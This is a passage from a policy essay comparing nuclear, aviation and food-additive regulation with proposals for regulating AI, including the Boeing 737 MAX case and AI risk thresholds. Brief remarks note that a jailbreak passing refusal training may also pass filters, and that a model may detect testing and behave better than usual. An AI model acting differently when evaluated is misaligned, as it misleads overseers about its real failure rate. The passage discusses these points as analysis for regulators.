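The agency also failed at one of these translations. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" of any kind should happen less than once in a million years, but they did not define the term. The staff spent several years trying to define it and found that, at that frequency, any workable definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. In 1993 the commissioners let them stop.

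### An event tree, and a flood

Analysts draw event trees to estimate how often core damage will happen. A tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether it works. For example, a hypothetical plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. Its backup generators fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can keep the fuel cool, but it fails 1 time in 50. The fuel is damaged only if both the generators and the pump fail.

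| Grid connection | Generators | Steam-driven pump | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Work | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | Safe |
| Lost | Fail | Works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.00049 | Safe |
| Lost | Fail | Fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 | Core damage |

The calculated frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years. That is a tenth of the core damage figure, about the most the advisory committee thought any single type of accident should contribute. A real assessment adds up the results of many such trees. Even before the total is known, the trees show where the risk comes from. In this plant, halving the failure rate of either backup would halve the risk from this sequence.

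The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both backup systems. The flood alone then causes core damage at a rate of 10⁻³ a year, a hundred times the figure in the table and ten times the NRC's benchmark. More reliable generators would hardly help, because the flood would disable them too. The plant needs a higher flood wall or a backup system that the flood can't reach.

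On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and some of the batteries. Three reactors lost their cooling and their cores melted. The generators gave less protection than their number suggested, because many of them stood low in buildings that the same wave could reach.

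Risk assessments can include floods, and in its guidance the NRC tells analysts to count both internal and external causes where they have the information. But the frequency of a flood larger than any on record is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump, so the NRC also tells staff to add qualitative judgement for external events. Defence in depth, an older, non-numerical safety principle, serves the same purpose by requiring several different kinds of protection even when the calculation suggests that fewer would be enough.

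Fukushima also raised the question of whether the goals should cover more than deaths. They leave out contaminated land, lost homes and economic damage. The accident forced mass evacuations and made whole districts uninhabitable for years, and most of this harm would not appear in a calculation of prompt deaths and cancers. In 2012, NRC staff offered the commissioners the option of a separate policy on property damage, and most of the advisory committee wanted to explore it. The commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead, and declined to treat preventing economic damage as equivalent to protecting health.

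### Why the goals are not limits

Whether a plant gets or keeps its licence does not depend on meeting the safety goals. In 1990 the commissioners reviewed a sample of risk assessments and found that the plants did better than the health objectives required, but concluded that the uncertainties were too large to use such figures as licensing standards. They wanted the staff to use the goals to judge the regulations as a whole, and to license each plant by whether it complied with those regulations. The staff later drafted a revised policy in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). At the commissioners' request, the draft said that the goals are "not limits, but goals". The commissioners never issued the revision, and the 1986 text still stands.

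In 1987 the advisory committee attributed the limits of the method to "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". The data vary, analysts don't fully understand what happens when a core melts, and no list of possible accidents is complete. How well people run the plant matters a great deal but is hard to represent in a tree. The committee still thought that staff and industry would make more consistent decisions with the numbers than without them.

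Under Part 53, an applicant proposes its own overall measure of risk and its own target, and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable. The 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice. Core damage frequency is another, though not for every design, because the fuel in a molten salt reactor is already liquid and "core damage" may have no clear meaning there. Some people asked the NRC to write the goals into law, and one commenter wanted "an actual number set" of acceptable risk. The NRC (2026) refused in its response to 915 comments on the draft rule.

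The rule does contain a number for one class of accidents. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that for "design-basis" accidents, the standard set that the plant's main safety equipment must handle, the applicant uses a radiation dose of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area. A commenter objected that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuating people at projected doses of 1 to 5 rem over four days. The NRC replied that 25 rem is a tool for choosing equipment, carried over from its other rules, and that it never meant the figure as an acceptable dose. It also said that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough".

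This answer has drawn criticism from both sides. One critic of the draft feared that vague targets would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an essay from a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues that the rule does not clearly define "safe enough" and leaves applicants with flexibility but also uncertainty. But the institute does not want the 1986 objectives as the definition. In an earlier submission, the Breakthrough Institute (2022) argued that the added cancer risk those objectives allow is so small that normal variation in cancer rates would hide it.

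That last point is correct, but it is a weak objection to a calculated target, because nobody could verify the core damage figure by observation either. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a design suffers core damage less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Regulators calculate such risks because they can't wait long enough to measure them. A stronger objection to Part 53 is that two applicants can now choose different measures, which makes it harder for the public to compare their plants.

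### The British duty to keep reducing risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more far outweighs the benefit. Regulators use numerical targets, but meeting one does not end the duty. If a cheap improvement is available, the operator has to make it, even at a plant that is already very safe.

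In the United States, the burden of justifying further safety improvements tends to fall on the regulator. Once a plant has adequate protection, the NRC can generally order an improvement only if it shows that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. Travers described the result as three regions. Where protection is inadequate, the agency must act whatever the cost. Above that level, it may require improvements that pass the cost test. Where no improvement can pass, it may not require any.

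In its 1983 trial safety goals, the NRC valued each person-rem avoided, meaning one rem of radiation to one person, at $1,000. A new valve expected to prevent 500 person-rem was therefore worth up to $500,000. If the valve cost $600,000, an American operator could decline to fit it, but a British operator would probably have to fit it, because $600,000 is not grossly more than $500,000.

American officials considered something closer to the British approach. In its 1980 draft, the advisory committee told operators to keep reducing risk as far as was reasonably achievable, and suggested spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death. The commissioners had dropped this general duty from their goals by 1983. They kept the cost test for the trial period, mainly for plants that missed the numerical objectives, but left it out of the final policy.

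The British duty is attractive for AI because total risk is so hard to calculate, and a regulator can apply the duty without knowing whether a model's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. It can ask whether the developer has left out a safeguard that works, costs little and is already used by competitors. But a company can do everything practicable and still have a product that is too dangerous to release, so British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. Deciding whether a risk is intolerable still requires an estimate of total risk.

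### The reforms under Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency had been working on Part 53 for years under a 2019 law, but it issued the final version as part of this revision. Other changes followed during 2026.

In October the NRC adopted a rule for reactors already authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War. A company that wants to sell such a design commercially can cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that the safety features work. It must identify which NRC requirements the earlier review satisfies, and address any change in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The NRC's reason is that its reviewers would not have to repeat another department's work. The executive order goes further, stating that the NRC should consider only new risks and not revisit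 those the other departments have addressed.

How much this matters will depend on what the earlier reviewers checked. A demonstration reactor can show that a passive cooling system removes heat as predicted, which is valuable evidence for a new technology. But a few years of smooth operation provide almost no evidence about accidents expected once in 10,000 years. The NRC still relies on analysis to assess those accidents, and someone has to have examined that analysis critically.

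The agency has also proposed looser rules on radiation exposure. The executive order had directed it to reconsider the assumption that any dose adds some risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Critics think the evidence is against loosening the rules. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) cites recent studies that found higher risks from low doses than earlier ones did. The campaign group calculates that exposure at the public limit of 100 millirem a year would give cancer to 1 in 100 people. Under the risk factor it uses, that would take about 85 years, so the figure describes a lifetime at the maximum dose. Few if any neighbours of a plant receive that much, and the NRC has found no measurable effect on the public from the routine operation of the plants it licensed. But the group is objecting to what the rules permit, and it has a point, because a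 year at the public limit carries a far higher calculated cancer risk than the safety goals allow.

The limit for workers is higher, at 5,000 millirem a year. Richardson, a critic interviewed by Scientific American, said their added lifetime cancer risk of up to 20 percent is far above what guidance on workplace carcinogens normally accepts. The magazine also reported that the NRC estimates the change would save the industry $9.53 million a year. A single plant can cost more than $30 billion, so the saving would do little to get new reactors built.

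The NRC changed its hearing rules in October as well, and in November it narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The executive order had called for the committee to shrink to the minimum the law requires and to focus on new and noteworthy issues. A panel of experts does add little by reviewing the tenth application for a familiar design, but most of the ideas in the safety goals came from this committee, as did many of the warnings about relying too heavily on those goals. Under Part 53, the staff must now judge risk measures that applicants have devised themselves, so the agency is taking on harder judgements while reducing outside review.

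### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a similarly structured scheme in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. They consider risk thresholds better founded because these refer directly to the harm people want to prevent, but they accept that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model.

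The NRC arrived at much the same arrangement. The health objectives are at the top, core damage frequency is in the middle, and the detailed rules that a plant's licence depends on are at the bottom. AI lacks the connection between the levels. NRC staff could use completed risk assessments of real plants to work out which release frequency would keep the risk to people living nearby below the objective. No comparable body of work connects a model's score on a hacking or biology test to a number of victims.

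The nuclear risk limits would transfer poorly to AI. A reactor mainly endangers people nearby, so limiting individual risk also keeps the total fairly low. A widely used AI model could affect people everywhere. If each of eight billion people bore an added 1 in 2 million risk of death a year, 4,000 deaths would be expected each year. A 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone would give each person the same risk. Most people would want a regulator to treat these two cases differently, but the 1986 objectives do not distinguish between them. An AI threshold would need limits on large accidents, such as the limits the advisory committee proposed in 1980.

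Proposals to copy the nuclear approach face a further difficulty: the safety goals exclude sabotage, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers that AI risk thresholds are supposed to cover. The commissioners explained in 1983 that they had no basis for measuring the risk of sabotage, and the staff repeated this in their draft of 2001. They dealt with attackers through separate security requirements. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker can look for the weakest part of a system and try again with a different method. If a filter stops 99 percent of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

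Several groups have tried to build the models anyway. Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), set out a procedure in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. Barrett and colleagues went further in quantifying risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of different kinds of cyberattack.

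Each of the nine has four main quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers broke an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They then asked how an AI model with a given score on standard hacking tests would change each quantity. Some answers came from human experts, who could revise their estimates during a structured process, and others came from language models playing the part of experts. A computer then drew values at random from the resulting ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

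To illustrate the chain with invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Now suppose an AI model increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by 20 percent each, and raises the success rate from 2 to 3 percent. The expected loss rises to about $26 million, 2.6 times as much, although no single quantity rises by more than half. Errors multiply too, so if each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction.

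Random errors would partly cancel, which the simulation takes into account, but shared errors would not. If the experts all overrate what a test score means for real attacks, every estimate that depends on the score will be too high. As with the flood, a single cause would affect them all. The same problem applies to safeguards, because a jailbreak that gets past a model's training to refuse may also get past the filter behind it. Multiplying the two failure rates would then greatly understate the chance that both fail.

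Experiments can replace some of the guesses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This result informs one estimate in a risk model of biological misuse, the chance that a beginner with AI help can do the practical work. An analyst who had assumed a large effect for AI models of that generation would have to lower the estimate.

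How far to lower it is less clear. In a trial of this size with two equal groups, a true doubling of novices' completion rate, from 10 percent unaided to 20 percent aided, would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. So a result like this is evidence against a very large effect but does not rule out a moderate one. The trial also tested beginners, while the people most able to cause a catastrophe may already have training. An analyst can use a pump's failure rate for decades, but Hong and colleagues' result was already dated when they published it, because developers had released stronger models.

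Other links cannot be tested in a trial. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to become terrorists, or count how many would attempt an attack if the work were easier. An AI risk model has to rely on expert judgement for these quantities, and critics who think the uncertainty is too deep for probabilities will reject the result. Such guesses make up most of the chain in an AI misuse model. Reactor analysts also use expert judgement, for rare earthquakes and the behaviour of molten fuel, but they combine it with measured failure rates and a long operating record.

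The NRC's advisers found risk assessment valuable for setting priorities and comparing safety problems decades before it became central to licensing, which suggests that a misuse model could still be useful for the same purposes. An AI regulator could use one to decide whether a better filter or tighter access to the AI model would remove more risk, since an error in the number of attackers would affect both options equally. If the regulator set a limit of 1 in a million a year, however, it could not use the misuse model to approve a product at 1 in 1.1 million and refuse another at 1 in 900,000.

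## Aircraft: type certification and checks delegated to the manufacturer

Aviation regulators also have a target for calculated risk, and unlike the NRC's safety goals, it is used directly in approving individual designs. The FAA looks for each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Employees of the manufacturer, acting on the FAA's behalf, do much of the checking against this target and many other rules. This delegation lets a fairly small agency certify a large industry's aircraft, but it also contributed to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

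### From application to airworthiness certificate

A manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate. With the application, it files a plan that describes the aircraft, its intended use and how the company will show that the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out seven phases between the application and mass production.

Early in the project, the FAA establishes the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Most come from the regulations in force on the date of the application, and they can be very specific. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal to copy this process for AI, cites a rule that emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has a novel feature that the regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, normally after inviting public comment.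 The Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions.

Special conditions can turn into general rules. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), an order to the agency's staff, gives the example of small aircraft built largely from composite materials. These aircraft needed special conditions in the 1980s, but in 1993 the FAA added suitable standards to its regulations, so it no longer had to write new conditions each time. Manufacturers also get some protection against changing demands, because once they and the FAA have agreed on the certification basis, the agency adds new policy only to correct an unsafe feature that it has also made other manufacturers correct. Anthropic had no comparable assurance in June 2026.

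The company and the FAA then agree on how to show compliance with each rule, whether by test, calculation, inspection or comparison with an existing aircraft. Before the official tests begin, FAA staff should be satisfied that good results would prove compliance. This makes it harder for a company to choose a favorable test after seeing the data.

Before a test, the manufacturer must confirm that the part or aircraft matches the design, and FAA inspectors can check this. The company's pilots make the required flights first, then the FAA reviews their results and chooses some flights to repeat with its own crews. The company must also write an argument linking the data to each rule, and an FAA "finding" is the official judgement that the argument succeeds. The company can reuse data from an earlier aircraft but must write a new argument, because a part that was safe on one helicopter may not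 be safe on another.

The FAA issues the type certificate once all the findings are in place. To get a production certificate as well, the manufacturer must show that its factories and suppliers can reproduce the design reliably. Finally, each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines this kind of approval as certifying that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition to operate safely.

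### One in a billion flight hours

The rule for system failures is that the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, gives these upper limits as averages per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
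| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | At least two deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that failures in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that the new aircraft should do better than one such accident in 10 million hours. In principle, a manufacturer would then have to add up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure and show that the total stayed below that limit. The officials found this onerous and rather impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than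 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,000 flight hours (all system failures)

1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 flight hours (each catastrophic failure)

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. The best-known figure in aviation safety is therefore calculated from a rough accident rate, a rough share and an assumed count, but its users can defend it because decades of flying have tested the method as a whole.

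The FAA describes an acceptably rare catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire life of an aircraft type. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet. If the design had 100 such potential failures, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average. In practice, many failures are much rarer than the limit, and the FAA states that these probability values are not accident-rate goals.

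A low calculated probability of failure is also not enough by itself. The design must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is, so designers have to add backups. The rule has narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that would do harm only in extremely rare conditions. The FAA also rejects a calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

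The numbers apply only to hazards that can be treated statistically, such as the failure of a component with a known record. For complex software, the FAA relies more on checking the development process, because a software error recurs every time the same conditions arise. This limitation mattered for the 737 MAX, whose software did what its designers had specified, and it also matters for AI.

### Why manufacturers check their own aircraft

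The FAA can't examine every drawing and test, so federal law lets it delegate findings to private individuals and organisations. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its employees approves designs or inspects aircraft for the agency. *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the company pays these employees, but they answer to the FAA when they work on its behalf.

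Such delegates do much of the work. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2015) counted more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers in the industry. One manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Consultants' draft findings, presented in slides from the FAA (2023), described a certification system that had kept handling more work "with proportionally fewer resources".

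The agency's staff order also acknowledges that heavy workloads limit FAA involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". It tells staff to keep special conditions, unusual findings and the decisions most critical to safety, and to treat the rest as suitable for delegation. FAA engineers may still review some delegated findings, but they are told not to reveal which ones, so that the company can't save its best work for those findings.

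There are good reasons for delegation besides money. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting official, and delegation lets the FAA use its specialists where they are most valuable. The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves, and that delegation multiplies the expertise available to enforce its rules. It also points out that Congress repeatedly told it to delegate more. The aviation reference article *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)* cites an international review of the 737 MAX in noting that other countries have similar programmes.

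Delegation creates a conflict of interest, because an engineer who holds up a late and expensive project hurts the company that pays her salary. Borfitz (2021) proposed moving the delegated work to a third party, which would be further from Boeing's financial pressures. An outside firm would still want to keep its client, however.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The FAA approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate first issued in 1967. Under the federal rule (reprinted by CustomsMobile), a changed aircraft needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch. Amending a certificate is reasonable when most of an aircraft has a long record in service. Amending the 737's certificate also let Boeing keep some older features, including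 a cockpit warning system that a completely new design could not have used.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they made the controls feel lighter than the regulations allow, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose at too high an angle, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

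Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. If the pilots could not cope, the failure would be catastrophic. The assumption therefore raised the acceptable probability from one in a billion per flight hour to one in 100,000, and exempted the failure from the ban on catastrophic single failures. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

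The rating also understated what a crew would face. A bad sensor would set off several other warnings at once, and MCAS could activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had not tested how crews would respond to that combination.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. Meanwhile, the FAA had delegated more and more of the project to Boeing's unit.

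Boeing had a commercial reason to conceal MCAS. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

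On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew tried to counteract MCAS for several minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for when the stabilizer on the tail moves without their command. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

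On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The pilots cut the power to the motor that moves the tail's stabilizer, as the procedure required, but couldn't move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying. All 157 people on board died. Other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and activated only once per event, and pilots had to train in a simulator to fly the plane.

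Delegation explains only part of this failure, although it often gets the blame. It did leave Boeing's employees judging a design that their employer badly wanted approved. But FAA engineers given the same hazard rating would also have had to question the four-second assumption to catch the problem, and dividing the work differently doesn't protect a regulator that doesn't know what the product does. The FAA alone was responsible for the decision after the first crash.

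### The 2020 Act and delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without pilot input. The FAA must approve each member of a company's delegated unit, and the act prohibits managers from interfering with them. Another section led the FAA to revise its guidance on system failures. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a failure should now document their expected response times, and can't count on them having exceptional skill or strength.

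The act also led to an expert panel on Boeing's safety management, which published its report on 26 February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to reduce interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against the unit's members.

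By then a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nothing was wrong with the approved design. The FAA had to rely on production checks to catch this kind of mistake, and those checks missed it.

Boeing has kept its delegated powers despite 346 deaths and a reform law. The FAA renewed them for three years from June 2025. It had earlier taken back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for some Boeing aircraft, but in autumn 2025 it returned part of that work, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly. The agency still prefers supervised delegation to doing all the checks itself.

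### A type certificate for AI models

Salvador's scheme closely follows aircraft certification, but it would also require developers to get permission before training an AI model, from a hypothetical regulator he calls the Federal AI Administration. The FAA doesn't have to authorise the construction of a prototype aircraft, which is harmless while it stays in its hangar. An AI model might be stolen or misused as soon as it exists.

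The scheme would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would apply for authorisation with a description of the model, a training schedule, safety measures, and proof that its data centres could resist theft. The developer would also predict the model's abilities at several points during training. It would have a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating them would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating them would risk a pause.

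The developer and the regulator would agree on a certification basis during the months of training. Each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test, and meeting all of them should be enough to justify release. As with aircraft, the regulator would set special conditions for unexpected features. For example, if a model learned during training to browse the web by itself, the regulator might require it to respect websites' limits on automated visitors.

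The developer would then run the agreed tests, using the best available methods to draw out the model's abilities. Officials would have full access to the model, watch some tests and repeat an unannounced sample. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it for a narrower use. Successful applicants would receive a deployment card stating the permitted uses. After release, they would have to keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors, and the regulator could order a recall.

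The deployment card is the most useful part of the design, because it would let a regulator decide separately on products that share a model, such as Fable and Mythos. Other parts have become outdated since 2024. Salvador took the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold from President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, and no model had crossed it when he wrote. The threshold is also a poor guide to ability. Salvador noted that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them reason for longer when they answer, and the threshold does not count that computation.

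Release schedules have changed even more. Salvador assumed that a developer released a new generation every one to two years, but Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 within half a year. A regulator would have to decide, as the FAA did with the MAX, whether each version was a new product or a change to an old one. Salvador would generally let developers adjust a released model while officials tested a sample of its behaviour. That is practical for small repairs, but MCAS also looked like a small addition to a familiar product. For AI, it would be safer to base the decision on how much the model's behaviour has changed, even if the developer made only a small alteration.

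Salvador supports the comparison by citing the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The record is still very good, but it comes from a mature technology with a detailed code of rules. Salvador accepts that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for AI or reliable tests for all of them.

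Only part of the one-in-a-billion rule would transfer to AI. A regulator could demand stronger evidence against worse outcomes, and could require that no single failed safeguard lead to a catastrophe. It could not calculate the probability of failure as engineers do for valves and sensors, because a model's mistakes don't come from parts wearing out at known rates. The choice of unit would also matter, because at one failure per billion requests, a service handling a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so tests could understate its failure rate.

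### Who should test AI, and how many people it takes

The FAA's rules suggest that an AI regulator should delegate very little at first. The FAA's staff order excludes new standards from full delegation until there is experience with them, and nearly every standard for testing frontier AI is new. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing nine auditing systems, eight of them American, including those for aircraft, medical devices and company accounts.

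Public bodies tended to do more of the checking where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few large firms dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products and the tests were standard, as with radio equipment. On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments directly test AI models for critical risks, especially when testers need to look inside the model or see information that could help an attacker. They would leave most reviews of company management, and simple tests of a model's answers, to private auditors under public supervision.

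The study shows how existing systems divide the work but doesn't measure whether they work well. It assumes that a system will be effective if its auditors suit the risks, and it uses aviation as one of its main examples of strong public involvement. The MAX case suggests that this label can overstate the public role when a manufacturer makes most of the findings.

For staffing, they counted the people who do audit work at each agency, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by the $25 billion they gave for the American AI industry in 2024:

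| Audit system | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft | About 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100 to 200 |

They concluded that a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff if it judged AI to be similarly critical. This estimate is rough, as the spread in the last column shows. To get the aviation figure, they had to assume that the FAA's employees divide their time evenly among their official tasks. They acknowledge that revenue is also a weak guide. If it quadrupled, the method would call for four times as many testers even if companies released no more models. But an AI regulator that did its own testing would need more staff than the aviation figure suggests, because the 1,800 FAA employees could not cope without the many more people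 whom manufacturers pay to make findings for them.

A second estimate is based on the number of people needed for testing. For a high-risk model, each of four demanding kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people one month: attacks on the model by outside experts, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use it, and assessments of its wider effects. One model would therefore need 40 to 400 people for a month. If developers together released 30 such models a year, the regulator would need 100 to 1,000 testers working all year.

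The government bodies that test AI today are at or below the bottom of that range. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and its budget was about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The difference in capacity is smaller than the difference in budget, because the American government can also use NSA specialists to test AI models' hacking abilities.

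Neither body has anything like the FAA's right to inspect. Both rely on developers to give them access to unreleased models, and neither can stop a launch.

Time is the other constraint. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, a modified version of an aircraft it already knew. When the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources were limited. The American framework allows at most 30 days, which is just enough for the month of testing that Stein and colleagues describe if all the teams start on the first day. That leaves no time for the developer to fix the problems the teams find and for anyone to retest the model.

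## Food ingredients: proof of a safe dose and the exemption from review

A regulator with a limited number of testers has to decide which products to examine. In 1958 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food, but exempted substances that experts generally recognise as safe. Approval usually depends on calculating a safe dose. The exemption is more controversial, because companies can decide for themselves that a substance qualifies.

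### From petition to regulation

A company that wants to use a new additive, such as a sweetener, files a petition. The eCFR's *Food Additive Petitions* lists what the petition must contain. The company must identify the substance and its impurities, state how much it wants to add and why, and show that this amount has the intended effect. It must describe a test that any properly equipped laboratory could use to measure the additive in food. It must also supply full reports of its safety studies, ordinarily including animal experiments, and explain any omission that would bias the evaluation. Before starting the experiments, it can ask the FDA whether they would produce adequate data, much as an aircraft manufacturer agrees on its tests with the FAA.

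The safety standard is "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the additive will do no harm when used as intended. The eCFR's *Food Additives* states that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness. Officials must consider how much of the substance people will probably consume and its cumulative effect alongside related substances in the diet.

If the evidence is good enough, the FDA issues a regulation that can specify the permitted foods, the maximum amount, how the substance is added and what the label says. When an additive needs a limit, the company should not propose one higher than the intended effect requires, even if the safety data would support it. The regulation approves a use of the substance rather than a particular company, so competitors may rely on it too. Most of the safety data become public once the FDA announces the petition.

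The FDA is supposed to decide on a petition within 90 days of filing, or 180 if it extends the period, but it can take far longer. It announced the Japanese company Ajinomoto's petition for the sweetener advantame in July 2009, and the approval took effect in May 2014. The FDA's *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption; Advantame* (2014) allows the sweetener in foods generally, except meat and poultry.

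### The acceptable daily intake

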